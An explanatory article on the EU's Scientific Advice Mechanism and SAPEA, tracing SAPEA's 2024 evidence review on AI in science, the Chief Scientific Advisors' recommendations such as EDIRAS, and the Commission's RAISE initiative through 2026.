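# SAPEA and the European Union's scientific advice on artificial intelligence

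## How SAPEA came about and how it advises the Commission (2014 to 2023)

SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies) is a consortium that reviews scientific evidence for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its members are networks of academies, the learned societies to which scientists and scholars elect their peers. SAPEA is one part of the Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism ("the Mechanism"). After SAPEA reviews what researchers know about a question, a separate group of up to seven scientists, the Chief Scientific Advisors ("the Advisors"), recommends what the Commission should do.

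SAPEA's early reviews mostly concerned food, plastics, health and energy. In July 2023, the Commissioners asked the Mechanism about the use of artificial intelligence in research, and SAPEA responded with *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). The Mechanism has since advised on AI in crisis management and on AI safety.

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, cited in European Commission, 2025) bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and sets rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model that a laboratory builds only to study tumours is therefore exempt, but a company that sells the same model to hospitals for diagnosis has to comply. So the EU shapes AI in research largely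 through funding, computing facilities and guidance, and scientific advice can make the most difference there.

### From one adviser to a group

The Mechanism replaced a single Chief Scientific Adviser, a post created in 2010 by José Manuel Barroso, then President of the Commission, and held until 2014 by the Scottish microbiologist Anne Glover. *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (Allegra, 2026) describes the post as having a very wide brief and few means to carry it out. Glover was to advise the President, help plan for emergencies, look ahead to new technologies and champion science in public. Parts of that brief overlapped with the work of the Commission's research department and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, which led to friction.

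Glover also got into public disputes with members of the European Parliament and campaign groups over pesticides, genetically modified organisms and endocrine disruptors (chemicals that interfere with hormones), and the Commission publicly distanced itself from her views. In July 2014 several non-governmental organisations wrote to the President asking him to scrap the post because they considered it opaque and thought it gave too much power to one unaccountable person.

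Barroso's successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, did not renew it. Under pressure from scientists, he instead announced the Mechanism in May 2015, and a Commission decision of 16 October 2015 gave it a legal basis. The Commission named the first seven Advisors that November, and they first met in January 2016. The presidents of SAPEA's five founding networks launched SAPEA in Brussels on 13 December 2016, according to Academia Europaea's *European academy networks launch Horizon 2020-funded SAPEA project* (2016).

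A group suited the Commission better than an individual had, partly because the Commission already worked with many kinds of expert groups. Allegra argues that a committee also answered some of the criticism of Glover's post, because one member's odd opinions or business ties have less influence in a group of seven. The Advisors serve for three to five years and keep their university jobs, giving the Commission 20 to 40 days a year. The Commission picks them more for general scientific standing than for knowledge of any one subject. They often have to advise on fields they know little about, which is why they need SAPEA. The third part of the Mechanism is a secretariat of five to eight Commission officials, who organise the work and handle contact with the rest of the Commission.

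### Five networks or six

SAPEA now has six member networks, though some descriptions say five. According to the project records in CORDIS, the Commission's database of EU-funded research, it had five under each of its first two grants, but not the same five.

| Grant | Period | Member networks | Evidence reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Horizon 2020) | 2016 to April 2022 | Academia Europaea, ALLEA, EASAC, Euro-CASE, FEAM | 10 |
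| Second (Horizon Europe) | May 2022 to December 2024 | Academia Europaea, ALLEA, Euro-CASE, FEAM, YASAS | 5, including AI in science |
| Third (Horizon Europe) | January 2025 to April 2029 | All six | In progress |

EASAC, which brings together the national science academies of the EU states, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, was thus absent when SAPEA wrote its first AI review. YASAS, a network of 22 young academies for early- and mid-career researchers, took part. According to the Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Our networks*, Academia Europaea has around 5,500 individual members, ALLEA federates more than 50 academies of sciences and humanities, Euro-CASE covers 23 academies of engineering and applied science, and FEAM covers 22 national academies and academy sections in medicine. Together the six networks represent over 120 academies from more than 40 countries.

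EU research money has paid for SAPEA from the start. ALLEA reported that the first grant was worth €6 million over four years. The third grant covers 100% of the costs, according to CORDIS's *Science Advice for Policy by European Academies (SAPEA 3)*. The Commission awarded it without inviting competing bids, on the grounds that only this consortium could reach nearly all of Europe's national academies. That grant began on 1 January 2025 and is due to end in April 2029, according to Academia Europaea's *Job Advertisement* for a SAPEA policy officer.

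### From request to recommendation

Any Commissioner can ask for advice, through the Commissioner for Research. The Advisors can also propose a subject, and SAPEA can suggest one to them. The European Commission's *From questions to answers* (2019) limits requests to specific issues where advice is critical to EU policy or law and no existing body already provides it. The second condition mainly keeps the Mechanism from duplicating the work of EU agencies such as the European Food Safety Authority, which advise on regulation in their own sectors.

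The secretariat then prepares a scoping paper with the Commission departments concerned. The paper gives the reasons for the request, the policy background, the exact questions, the deadline and the type of document the Commission will receive. The Advisors make recommendations in a scientific opinion, while in an explanatory note they set out the evidence without making recommendations. They have also issued statements. The Advisors can ask for a different focus or send the paper back for clarification, but the Commissioner for Research makes the final decision on it "in cooperation with the Advisors".

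One Advisor leads the work, and SAPEA normally reviews the evidence. The academies nominate experts, and SAPEA selects from them a working group that covers several disciplines. Members are unpaid and need not belong to an academy. Under the current grant, SAPEA aims for at least 10% early-career and 30% mid-career researchers, according to CORDIS. Specialists at Cardiff University support the group with systematic literature reviews, in which they search by a set method and document what they did. SAPEA also runs workshops where further experts discuss the evidence, and the Advisors may attend. Outside scientists review the draft before SAPEA publishes it.

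SAPEA produces an evidence review report. It may set out policy options in the report, but the terms of its grant rule out recommendations. The Advisors make those in a much shorter opinion, where they are also meant to explain uncertainties and relevant minority views among scientists. They present a draft to the Commission departments concerned before adopting the opinion. They aim for consensus and record any dissent. Their chair sends the opinion to the Commissioner for Research, who passes it to the other Commissioners, and the secretariat publishes it with the evidence.

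Allegra found that in practice the work is largely iterative and many steps run in parallel, although the formal procedure puts the review of knowledge before the advice. The Advisors start thinking about their advice before the review is finished, so the two documents are developed less separately than the published versions suggest.

The Mechanism is also slow. SAPEA published its AI review about nine months after the Commissioners' request. According to a summary of one of the Advisors' talks in SAPEA's *Interaction of academies on science advice* (2024), the Mechanism is "not necessarily the best avenue for giving quick advice" and is strongest on complex problems that affect society as a whole. AI is complex, but it also changes quickly, so evidence on what models can do may be out of date by the time the Advisors sign their opinion. The third grant does include a request for SAPEA to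 provide faster formats, such as short evidence reports and quick expert consultations.

### What the safeguards protect against

Declarations of interest show whether an expert stands to gain from a particular answer. The Advisors' declarations are public in the Commission's register of expert groups, according to the European Commission's *About the advisors*. The rules for SAPEA's experts have drawn a formal complaint. In 2019 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, asked the Commission to clarify its policy on declarations by experts whom SAPEA had nominated. The Commission replied in *Comments of the Commission on a request for information*. The request was reasonable because the Commission relies on these experts' work but lets a consortium choose them.

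Jan Wörner, who chaired the group that updated SAPEA's quality guidelines, has defended a fairly permissive approach to such interests. He is president of acatech, the German engineering academy that coordinated the first two grants and brings industry and academia together. At a SAPEA webinar in September 2023, he pointed out that people tend to look for conflicts of interest in companies, while universities, political parties and ministries also have strong interests. He thinks handling these interests well requires openness, but not always excluding people. This argument carries some weight for AI, because much of the expertise is inside companies. But even when an expert's interest is disclosed, readers still have to guess how much it influenced the text.

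SAPEA's other safeguards deal with the text itself. Its *Guidelines on Advising Policymakers and Society* (2017), the first quality guidelines it adopted and replaced in 2023, set the same procedures for every working group, so that standards do not depend on who the members are. Systematic searches make it harder for authors to cite only the studies they like. The Academia Europaea Cardiff Knowledge Hub checks the reports for plagiarism. The European Commission's guidance also requires the advice to include a statement of its methods and allows the Advisors to use only evidence that is public by the time they publish. The restriction to public evidence lets outsiders check the sources and excludes confidential studies, including any a company might offer in support of its own product. In AI, it also prevents the Advisors from using the many test results that developers keep private.

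AI is now a tool for the advisers as well as a subject of their advice. Under the third grant, SAPEA must develop procedures and quality controls for using AI within the Mechanism, and EASAC's *SAPEA* names EASAC as the network in charge of that work. Participants in SAPEA's 2023 webinar had already agreed that AI tools were acceptable for collating and summarising evidence and for translating research from other languages, provided that people assess the output critically and make the judgements themselves.

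### How independent is the advice?

The Mechanism's standing depends on its claim to be independent, but several facts count against that claim. The Commission chooses the question, pays all of SAPEA's costs and appoints the Advisors. Commission officials staff the secretariat, which helps prepare and edit the opinion, and Commission departments see the draft.

The rules limit what the Commission can do with these powers. Its departments may comment on the scoping paper only to correct facts and to keep it relevant to current policy and law. They see the draft opinion in order to check facts about policy, make sure that it answers the question and seek clarification. A separate committee identifies candidates for the group of Advisors, who then serve in a personal capacity. Opinions are routinely published after adoption, so the Commission would have to break its own guidance to withhold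 one it disliked. The funding is less worrying than it first seems, because the scientists who write the reviews get none of it as pay. However, SAPEA's staff depend on the next grant, and the Commission is their only customer.

These protections cover SAPEA's answers far better than the questions it is given, as the request on AI shows. CORDIS's *Science Advice for Policy by European Academies* documents the first grant, and the CORDIS record for the second quotes the request, which was about how the Commission could "accelerate a responsible uptake of AI in science". Accepting that wording means accepting that uptake should speed up. The word "responsible" gives a working group reason to write at length about risks, but nobody had asked whether slower adoption might be better for some fields.

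Allegra sees this closeness to policymakers as partly deliberate. After the mad cow disease crisis in 1996, the EU separated the scientists who assess food risks from the officials who decide what to do about them, and its advisory bodies came to rely mainly on their independence to earn trust. The Mechanism's design relaxes this separation a little, on the theory that policymakers won't read advice that ignores their needs. The secretariat is supposed to coordinate with the Commission's departments while shielding the Advisors from them. Allegra, who has worked at the Commission, judges that this division of labour "can partially mitigate" the tension between independence and relevance. Allegra also reports a much harsher view among some scholars and civil society groups, who hold that narrow interests have captured the way regulators use science. They are criticising scientific advice in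 regulation generally, though, while the Mechanism mostly handles broader questions.

It is harder to establish whether the advice changes policy. For the first grant, CORDIS lists Commission documents that used or cited SAPEA's reviews, including a 2018 bioeconomy strategy, which drew on the review *Food from the Oceans*, and a 2021 consultation paper on ageing. The list comes from the project's own reporting to its funder, and a citation is weak evidence of influence because officials can cite a review to support a decision they have already made. SAPEA's 2024 strategic plan summarises an internal review and a stakeholder consultation, but SAPEA was again assessing itself.

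## What the academies' review of AI in science found (July 2023 to April 2024)

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president and acting research commissioner, sent the Advisors the request in July 2023. She took it as given that researchers should adopt AI faster, and asked how the Commission could bring this about responsibly in order to boost the EU's innovation and prosperity, strengthen its position in science and help solve its societal problems. The scoping paper split this into four key areas:

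- vision and foresight: what AI could do for scientific productivity, and with what effects on society
- the scientific process: how AI changes research and the way science governs itself
- people: the education, skills and careers of researchers
- policy design: what the Commission should do to help researchers take up AI

SAPEA's working group took "responsible" uptake of AI to mean uptake in line with EU values and the basic commitments of science. It based those commitments on four norms described by the sociologist Robert Merton. Scientists should judge a claim by its evidence rather than by who makes it, treat findings as common property, work for the benefit of science alone, and accept nothing without scrutiny. Keeping a company's model secret conflicts with these norms, however good the model is.

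The group set out to cover only AI in research, not AI's effects on wider society, but didn't keep to this very strictly. The chapter on risks covers voice scams, deepfake pornography and military AI. Yet when a peer reviewer complained that the draft ignored gaps in the evidence on arts and culture, the group replied that this was out of scope.

### Four months of work

SAPEA received 172 nominations and formed a group of six. Its chairs were Anna Fabijańska of Lodz University of Technology and Andrea Emilio Rizzoli of the Dalle Molle institute for AI in Switzerland. Rizzoli replaced Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in September 2023. The other members were Paul Groth (University of Amsterdam), Patrícia Martinková (Czech Academy of Sciences), Arlindo Oliveira (Instituto Superior Técnico, Portugal) and Karen Yeung (Birmingham Law School). Yeung is a lawyer, and the other five came from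 computing and statistics. Experts from other disciplines contributed mostly through workshops.

The group worked from October 2023 to January 2024, and SAPEA called the result a "rapid" review. The literature searches varied in depth. The largest, on 2 August 2023, looked for reviews and surveys with AI in the title. It returned 763 records from Scopus, 596 from Web of Science and 112 from the ACM Guide to Computing Literature. The Cardiff team removed duplicates, leaving 887. Searches on skills in early November produced 635 records from Web of Science and 210 from ERIC, a database of education research. The policy searches were less thorough. One on responsible uptake, on 20 November, found 25 papers, of which the team kept 11, and the synthesis for this key area used only abstracts. A search on research funding on 18 January 2024 returned 44,768 hits in Overton, a database of policy documents,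 and the searcher took relevant results from the first three pages.

Three workshops added expert opinion. The first, on the scientific process, brought together 18 invited experts on 15–16 November. Nine experts attended the second, on people, on 7 December, and nine attended the third, on policy, on 10 January. A separate foresight workshop on 26–27 October covered the first key area. Its 27 participants imagined science in 2035, and SAPEA published their ideas with a disclaimer that they were not part of the evidence review.

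Four outside scientists then reviewed the draft without knowing who had written it, and three of them found the conclusions well supported. SAPEA acknowledges that nobody systematically checked the literature for sponsorship or conflicts of interest, although the group itself urges journal editors to require authors to disclose their funding.

SAPEA grades its key findings by uncertainty. "Little uncertainty" is supposed to mean a large body of evidence and systematic analyses, while "high uncertainty" means little evidence and no systematic analysis. SAPEA does not always apply the grades consistently. One chapter assigns "high uncertainty" to the statement that AI may open up opportunities in qualitative research, for which no systematic evidence exists, and the next chapter assigns it "little uncertainty".

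### The computing gap

The best-supported finding is that companies have overtaken universities in building AI. Universities released most of the significant machine-learning systems until 2014. In 2022 companies released 32 and universities three, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which SAPEA cites. Cost explains much of the change. Training PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, cost an estimated $8 million, about 160 times as much as OpenAI's earlier GPT-2.

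SAPEA also relies heavily on Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023). They found that the average industry model in 2021 was 29 times bigger than the average academic one. On Canada's national research computing platform, demand for graphics processors (the chips most used for AI) had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform had recently met only a fifth of it. New researchers have also moved towards industry, which took 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020.

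The academies' comparison of public and private spending is looser. Industry spent an estimated $340 billion on AI in 2021, against $1.2 billion from the European Commission and $1.5 billion from US non-defence agencies. The first number covers a whole sector, including products, while the other two are single public budgets. The gap is surely large, but these figures are a poor measure of the gap in research spending.

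Start-ups and even AI laboratories depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for rented computing power. Researchers also depend on companies' models. When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it sold access through an interface without releasing the model itself, so outsiders could use it but couldn't inspect it or build on it.

The review said only that the largest AI infrastructures were outside Europe. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at less than 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These figures combine companies and universities, so Europe's scientists can use only part of the EU's share. The Commission adds that the EU led the world in publications using AI until 2017, before China and the United States overtook it.

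Access to models has improved more than access to computing power. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. A university with enough chips can therefore run a model close to the state of the art, but training one is still much harder.

### Discovery and automation

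Use of AI had spread widely but unevenly across research by 2022, with data-rich fields adopting it first. SAPEA cites Hajkowicz and colleagues (2022), who found that AI-related work had grown over three decades from under 1% to 10% of publications in the physical sciences. The share was 30% in computer science, but only 4% in the health and life sciences and 4% in the social sciences and humanities.

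Some of the AI systems in the review predict what scientists once had to measure or simulate. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures with more than 90% accuracy, when working out a single structure could take a doctoral student years. AI weather models produce forecasts in minutes that match or beat simulations run on supercomputers. Other systems search very large numbers of possibilities. One neural network identified 2.2 million stable crystal structures, and another helped to find a new family of antibiotics. Others control physical systems, such as the plasma in a fusion reactor. Coscientist, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, planned chemistry experiments and carried them out with laboratory robots.

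This evidence shows that AI can help, but not how often it does. The group deliberately chose the most successful uses and left out "controversial evidence", and it found no comprehensive evaluation of AI's effect on science as a whole. The review therefore has no failure rate to compare with successes such as AlphaFold, and no estimate of what researchers would have achieved by spending the same money on other methods.

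The 2023 findings are most out of date on mathematics. SAPEA reports that participants in the foresight workshop thought AI would still be unlikely to produce genuinely new ideas "such as new mathematical theorems" by 2035. That forecast proved wrong within three years. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes an AI proof, released by OpenAI that month, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. On 2 December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half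 of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI.

These results came from companies' own models, some of which outsiders cannot use, so they also support the review's concern about who controls the best tools. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians want understanding, for which a solution is only a proxy, and that the race for solutions harms the field. The foresight participants did better here, as they expected AI to divide scientists into those who look for explanations and those who, like engineers, adopt whatever passes the tests.

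### Reproducibility and closed models

A result is reproducible if independent researchers get the same or a similar result using the same or similar methods. SAPEA concludes, with "little uncertainty", that commercial secrecy makes results harder to reproduce and leaves academics dependent on companies. The studies it cites support some parts of this conclusion much better than others.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) provides the strongest evidence, identifying more than 300 papers affected by data leakage. Leakage happens when the way researchers collect or prepare their data creates a false link between the inputs and what the model is meant to predict. For example, if scans of the same patient end up in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by recognising the patient and then fail on new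 ones. But researchers make this mistake with models they train themselves, so it would happen even if every company published everything. Critics can find it most easily when code and data are open.

SAPEA also cites Philip Ball's *Nature* article *Is AI leading to a reproducibility crisis in science?* (2023), which quotes scientists who say AI papers full of errors are everywhere. They may be right, but SAPEA notes that nobody has systematically measured error in scientific papers.

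SAPEA's case about closed models draws on different sources, which are mostly arguments from how the models work. One is a blog post, Rogers and colleagues' *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023). SAPEA cites Wang and colleagues' *On the transparency of large AI models* (2023) for the claim that users of closed models can't give the details about model, data and computing conditions that journals normally expect. Saphra and colleagues (2023) add that many academics in language processing check their results with ChatGPT, so one closed system becomes the standard for judging other work. Ahmed and colleagues add that public scientists can't test the tools for themselves because companies rarely publish code and training data.

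The argument is strong. If a company doesn't disclose its training data, a researcher can't rule out leakage, because the test questions may have been in that data. The company can also change or withdraw the model after the paper comes out. "Little uncertainty" therefore fits the claim that researchers can't get what they need to replicate work done with closed models. But SAPEA doesn't count the findings that failed to replicate because the model was closed, so its evidence doesn't show how much this has damaged the scientific record.

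Two developments have since narrowed the problem. A researcher who downloads a model can keep a fixed copy and let others rerun the work, although the training data usually stays secret. In mathematics, secrecy matters less for correctness than the review's argument suggests. OpenAI published its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in a form that the proof-checking language Lean can verify, so anyone can confirm it without access to the model. The review's argument still holds for claims about drugs or historical texts, because no such checker exists for them.

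### Biased data, poor judgement and misuse

SAPEA attributes much of AI's poor performance to its training data, which may contain wrong labels, go out of date or differ from the population the model is used on. In health research, privacy rules leave few public datasets, so many teams train on the same ones and their models may not work elsewhere. Models also pick up social bias. Systems that recommend jobs, for instance, reproduce the pay gap between men and women. There is good evidence that such bias exists, but SAPEA found no systematic study of how carefully scientists who use AI look for it.

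The group also concluded with little uncertainty that AI tools couldn't reliably review papers or assess grants. Its main evidence was an experiment with the UK's Research Excellence Framework, the exercise that grades university research for funding. Thelwall and colleagues (2023) trained models on provisional scores from human reviewers. Accuracy never exceeded 75%, even in the best fields, and was close to guesswork in the arts, humanities and social sciences. However, the models worked from citation rates, titles, keywords and similar information, so the experiment is weak evidence about present-day language models, which can read the whole paper. Several workshop participants also objected that peer review is a conversation among scientists that they can't legitimately hand to a machine, however good it is.

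SAPEA is more cautious about misuse and grades the evidence on bioweapons, cyberattacks and mass misinformation as somewhat uncertain. Its concern most directly related to science is fraud, because generative AI helps paper mills, companies that sell fake research papers. SAPEA reports that predatory journals, which charge authors fees and publish almost anything, grew from about 1,000 in 2010 to at least 13,000 "today". This is misleading because the source is an *Economist* article from May 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Fraud had therefore reached that scale without such chatbots, though they have presumably made it cheaper since.

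### Careers and skills

Researchers were under strain before AI arrived. In one study that SAPEA cites, 32% to 42% of academic employees were at risk of a common psychiatric disorder. Only 15.9% of proposals to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, won funding in 2022. The group worried that having to learn AI as well would add to the pressure, but rated this as highly uncertain.

SAPEA was more confident that AI would support researchers and not replace them. The evidence for this does not look strong. One study drew its conclusion from 956 newspaper articles published in 2020, which record what journalists wrote about AI at work. Others reasoned that science involves too much creativity and specialised knowledge for full automation. SAPEA also thought that agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, were still too limited for broad use. In *Research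 acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours. This result covers one company's own work on AI, and most of a scientist's job consists of other tasks, but it makes SAPEA's 2024 conclusion look less certain.

The advice on skills has held up better. SAPEA wanted researchers to know what AI can and can't do, check its output, and understand the law and ethics of using data. It also warned that people who let a tool write their code or analyse their data may lose the skill to notice its mistakes. Training can reach many people. Over a million students had signed up for Elements of AI, a free online course from Finland, and about 40% of participants were women, more than double the average for computer science courses.

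### The policy options

SAPEA offered five options.

| Option | Problem it answers |
|---|---|
| A public European centre for AI research, also open to scientists who use AI in other fields | Universities can't match companies' computing power and data |
| Guidelines, benchmarks and protocols for AI in research | Invalid or irreproducible results; unclear legal and ethical duties |
| Training, and better early careers in public AI research | Gaps in researchers' skills; loss of talent to companies |
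| A publicly funded ranking of journals by rigour and integrity | Fake papers and predatory journals |
| An "AI for social protection" institute | Threats to safety, security, democracy and sustainability |

There is evidence, of varying quality, for the problems in the right-hand column, but the options come mainly from the working group's judgement and the January workshop. SAPEA acknowledges that the group didn't review evaluation studies and so couldn't say how well any option was likely to work. The group called the options "starting points".

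Guidelines look like the safest of the five proposals. They are cheap and directly address errors such as data leakage, and the European Commission could make compliance a condition of its grants. In a survey the Commission cites, 63% of researchers named the lack of guidelines as a concern. The journal ranking is more doubtful. SAPEA wants it to replace crude citation counts, but doesn't explain how assessors would measure rigour across thousands of journals. It also suggests that the academy networks, which are its own members, might help run the ranking. The social protection institute has the weakest connection to the question the Commission asked. It would monitor dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons and report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most advanced models.

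The research centre was the most ambitious option, and the Advisors later developed the idea into EDIRAS, their proposed European Distributed Institute for AI in Science. SAPEA imagined a facility with "massive computational power", a sustainable cloud, a store of well-curated datasets and a unit to develop standards and training. It would free young researchers from teaching and from pressure to publish quickly. Public scientists could then build models that companies have no commercial reason to build, and publish all the details. But commercial models would remain closed, so scientists could avoid relying on them only if the public models were good enough to use instead. SAPEA did not estimate how much computing power the centre would need or what it would cost. It also left open whether the centre should have one site or many, and admitted that earlier European science initiatives of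 this size had had "mixed success". The group had asked for a literature search on how large public research structures had performed, but the chapter cites no such evaluation, and SAPEA suggested that the Commission investigate this itself.

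## What the Advisors recommended and what the EU did (2024 to 2026)

The Advisors chose which of SAPEA's options to recommend in a scientific opinion dated 27 March 2024. Margrethe Vestager and the research commissioner, Iliana Ivanova, received it on 15 April, according to acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science* (2024). Three Advisors led the work: Nicole Grobert, a materials scientist at Oxford who chaired the group; Maarja Kruusmaa, who works on biorobotics; and Alberto Melloni, a historian of Christianity. All seven Advisors endorsed the opinion.

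The Advisors pointed out that the EU had an AI law and many AI programmes but no policy for helping scientists use AI. Their four recommendations amount to a proposal for such a policy.

### The four recommendations

The Advisors' first recommendation was to make funding for research with AI flexible enough to keep up with the technology. It is the largest recommendation, with seven of their 18 specific proposals, including a new institute, a council to fund scientists, a body to monitor AI in research, and money for green AI and for AI tools for scientific work. The Advisors also asked for tools to assess and report misuse, such as bioweapon development, fraud and hacking.

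In their second recommendation, which is mostly about data, the Advisors said that researchers in every field and country should have fair access to large, well-documented datasets, including some that companies hold. They suggested a dedicated EU fund to pay for such data, and contracts requiring companies that receive public data to share their own in return. They also wanted a mandatory EU watermark to distinguish real research data from material produced with AI.

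In the third recommendation, the Advisors asked the EU to connect the new institute to its existing supercomputers and research facilities. They also wanted support for European companies that serve researchers, because they thought large multinationals were "harvesting" European research results, code and data. The fourth recommendation covers training, keeping AI talent in Europe, and making sure that AI serves people and not only profit. It is the vaguest of the four, but it includes one firm rule that nobody should use children's personal or research data for commercial profiling, even with their parents' permission.

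The Advisors kept three of SAPEA's five options: the research centre, the guidelines and the training. They dropped the public ranking of journals and the "AI for social protection" institute, but moved some of the institute's tasks into their proposals on monitoring and misuse. They added a funding council, money for green AI and help for European companies.

### EDIRAS and the AI in Science Council

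EDIRAS would serve scientists in all disciplines at publicly funded universities and non-profit research institutes. Like the centre SAPEA had imagined, it would offer them computing power, a cloud service, curated datasets, and help with standards and training. It would also give them access to experts from different disciplines.

The Advisors wanted EDIRAS to support researchers who use AI in any field, especially fields where few people use it yet, rather than pursue a single flagship goal.

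The European AI in Science Council would provide the money. The Advisors wanted its funding to be flexible enough for the council to respond quickly to developments abroad, try out new ideas and help researchers who know little about AI. A historian who wanted to use AI on a large archive, for instance, could get a grant from the council, then go to EDIRAS for computing time and help training a model.

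EDIRAS's relation to EuroHPC is less clear. EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries develop shared supercomputers that public researchers can already use free of charge. The Advisors describe EuroHPC as the "computing power provider", so it would presumably keep running the machines while EDIRAS helped scientists get access to them. But they also list "massive" computing power among the things EDIRAS itself would provide. They don't say whether EDIRAS would buy its own chips, how many it would need or what they would cost, which is a serious omission in a plan meant to make up for universities' shortage of computing power.

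They also found that many scholars, including top AI experts, barely knew how to get access to existing tools and facilities. A coordinating body could help with this part of the problem without buying any hardware.

### One "CERN for AI" or many sites

The Advisors' opinion mentions an existing proposal for a "CERN for AI", a large-scale investment in publicly owned and run AI infrastructure. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" while seeking a second term as Commission President (Science|Business, 2025). Her political guidelines called for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. Despite the similar name, this sounded more like a research institute than the grant-giving council the Advisors had in mind.

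CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where European countries jointly built machines that none would have built alone. The main argument for copying it is scale. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which is easier when the chips are in one place. A single centre could also gather enough good researchers to compete with companies for talent, and one management would be accountable for the results.

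Grobert replied as soon as von der Leyen announced her priorities. In European Interest's *How an AI institute is designed really matters, science advisors say* (2024), she welcomed the fact that the proposal was "gaining traction", but argued that a distributed institute would avoid some pitfalls of "a single monolithic entity". According to the longer argument in the opinion, a big science project has to be in one place if it depends on a single physical instrument, as particle physics does. Scientists who use AI share no such instrument, and a network can work with existing bodies and add new sites as needs change.

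The two camps wanted different things. A single site makes more sense for training models that compete with those of the biggest companies, and a network for helping biologists and linguists use AI. The Commission had asked the Advisors about helping researchers use AI, so recommending a network fits the question. But their evidence for it is thin. They cite a study by Rüland (2023) for the point that big science projects can be centralised or distributed, which doesn't show that distributed ones work better.

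### From the promise to RAISE

In September 2024, von der Leyen included the research council in her mission letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The plan then appeared in the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic programme of January 2025. On 23 May 2025, the Council of the EU, where the national governments meet, adopted conclusions entitled "Towards the EU strategy on AI in science". The Commission presented the strategy on 8 October 2025. By then the project had a new name, Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE).

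RAISE is a virtual institute that aims to advance AI itself and to spread its use in other sciences. It consists mainly of networks of existing laboratories. Each thematic network covers one scientific field, and a further network links leading AI laboratories. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, told the launch conference in Copenhagen that RAISE would create no new physical institute and was about "connecting the dots" between scientists.

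The Commission attached three sums to it.

The strategy put funding for the pilot at €108 million. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025), the press release for the launch on 3 November, gives €107 million. Of this, €75 million is for networks of laboratories and for doctoral training. Science|Business lists another €32 million for laboratory automation, which makes up the total. It also lists €30 million for foundation models, large models that scientists can adapt to many tasks, but that call belongs to the 2025 research programme and seems to be in addition to the €107 million.

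**Up to €600 million** from Horizon Europe is for dedicated access to "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites that the EU wants to build with governments and companies. It is by far the biggest sum that RAISE brings to researchers, and the least certain, because the sites don't exist yet. In November 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the plan for seven gigafactories had yet to fully take off because governments were still fighting over competitiveness spending in the next EU budget.

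Horizon Europe put about €1.6 billion into AI in 2025, including about €0.7 billion for AI in science. The Commission aims to double both amounts by 2028, which would bring total AI spending to over €3 billion a year. However, the EU has not yet settled the budget for the research programme that starts in 2028.

Smaller existing supercomputers may matter more in the meantime. The Commission is building "AI Factories" around new and upgraded EuroHPC machines and expects them to more than triple EuroHPC's AI computing capacity. Selected EU-funded research projects can use EuroHPC without a second scientific review and get priority over other requests.

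### What RAISE did in its first year

Much of the work in 2026 was organisational. SCIANCE, a €3 million project to pilot the RAISE secretariat and draw up a research agenda, began in January, according to the European Science Foundation's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026). The foundation coordinates the project with 12 partners. ERCIM News gives its length as 30 months, so it should end around mid-2028. Ten working groups are contributing to the agenda, on subjects ranging from astronomy to the social sciences and humanities.

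The research money has moved more slowly. The call for the first thematic networks closed on 21 April 2026, according to HaDEA (2025), the EU agency that runs it. These networks have €28 million and cover materials science, and agriculture and environmental pollution. *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, a Slovenian government presentation of the call, specifies that materials scientists should lead the materials network, not AI specialists. This is in the spirit of the Advisors' proposal, but the choice of materials science is not, because the Advisors wanted to favour the fields that use AI least and the Commission itself describes materials science as one of those adopting it fastest.

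Applications for the €30 million doctoral networks did not close until 24 November 2026, according to a Scottish Enterprise (2026) calendar. At the launch, some scientists worried that most RAISE projects might not start until 2028 or 2029.

In October 2026 the Commission invited businesses and foundations to pledge computing time, access to models, data or training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were the first to commit. Mistral also agreed to develop a foundation model for physics with CERN. The Commission launched three websites the same day: a Hub for information, a Forum for discussion and an Observatory.

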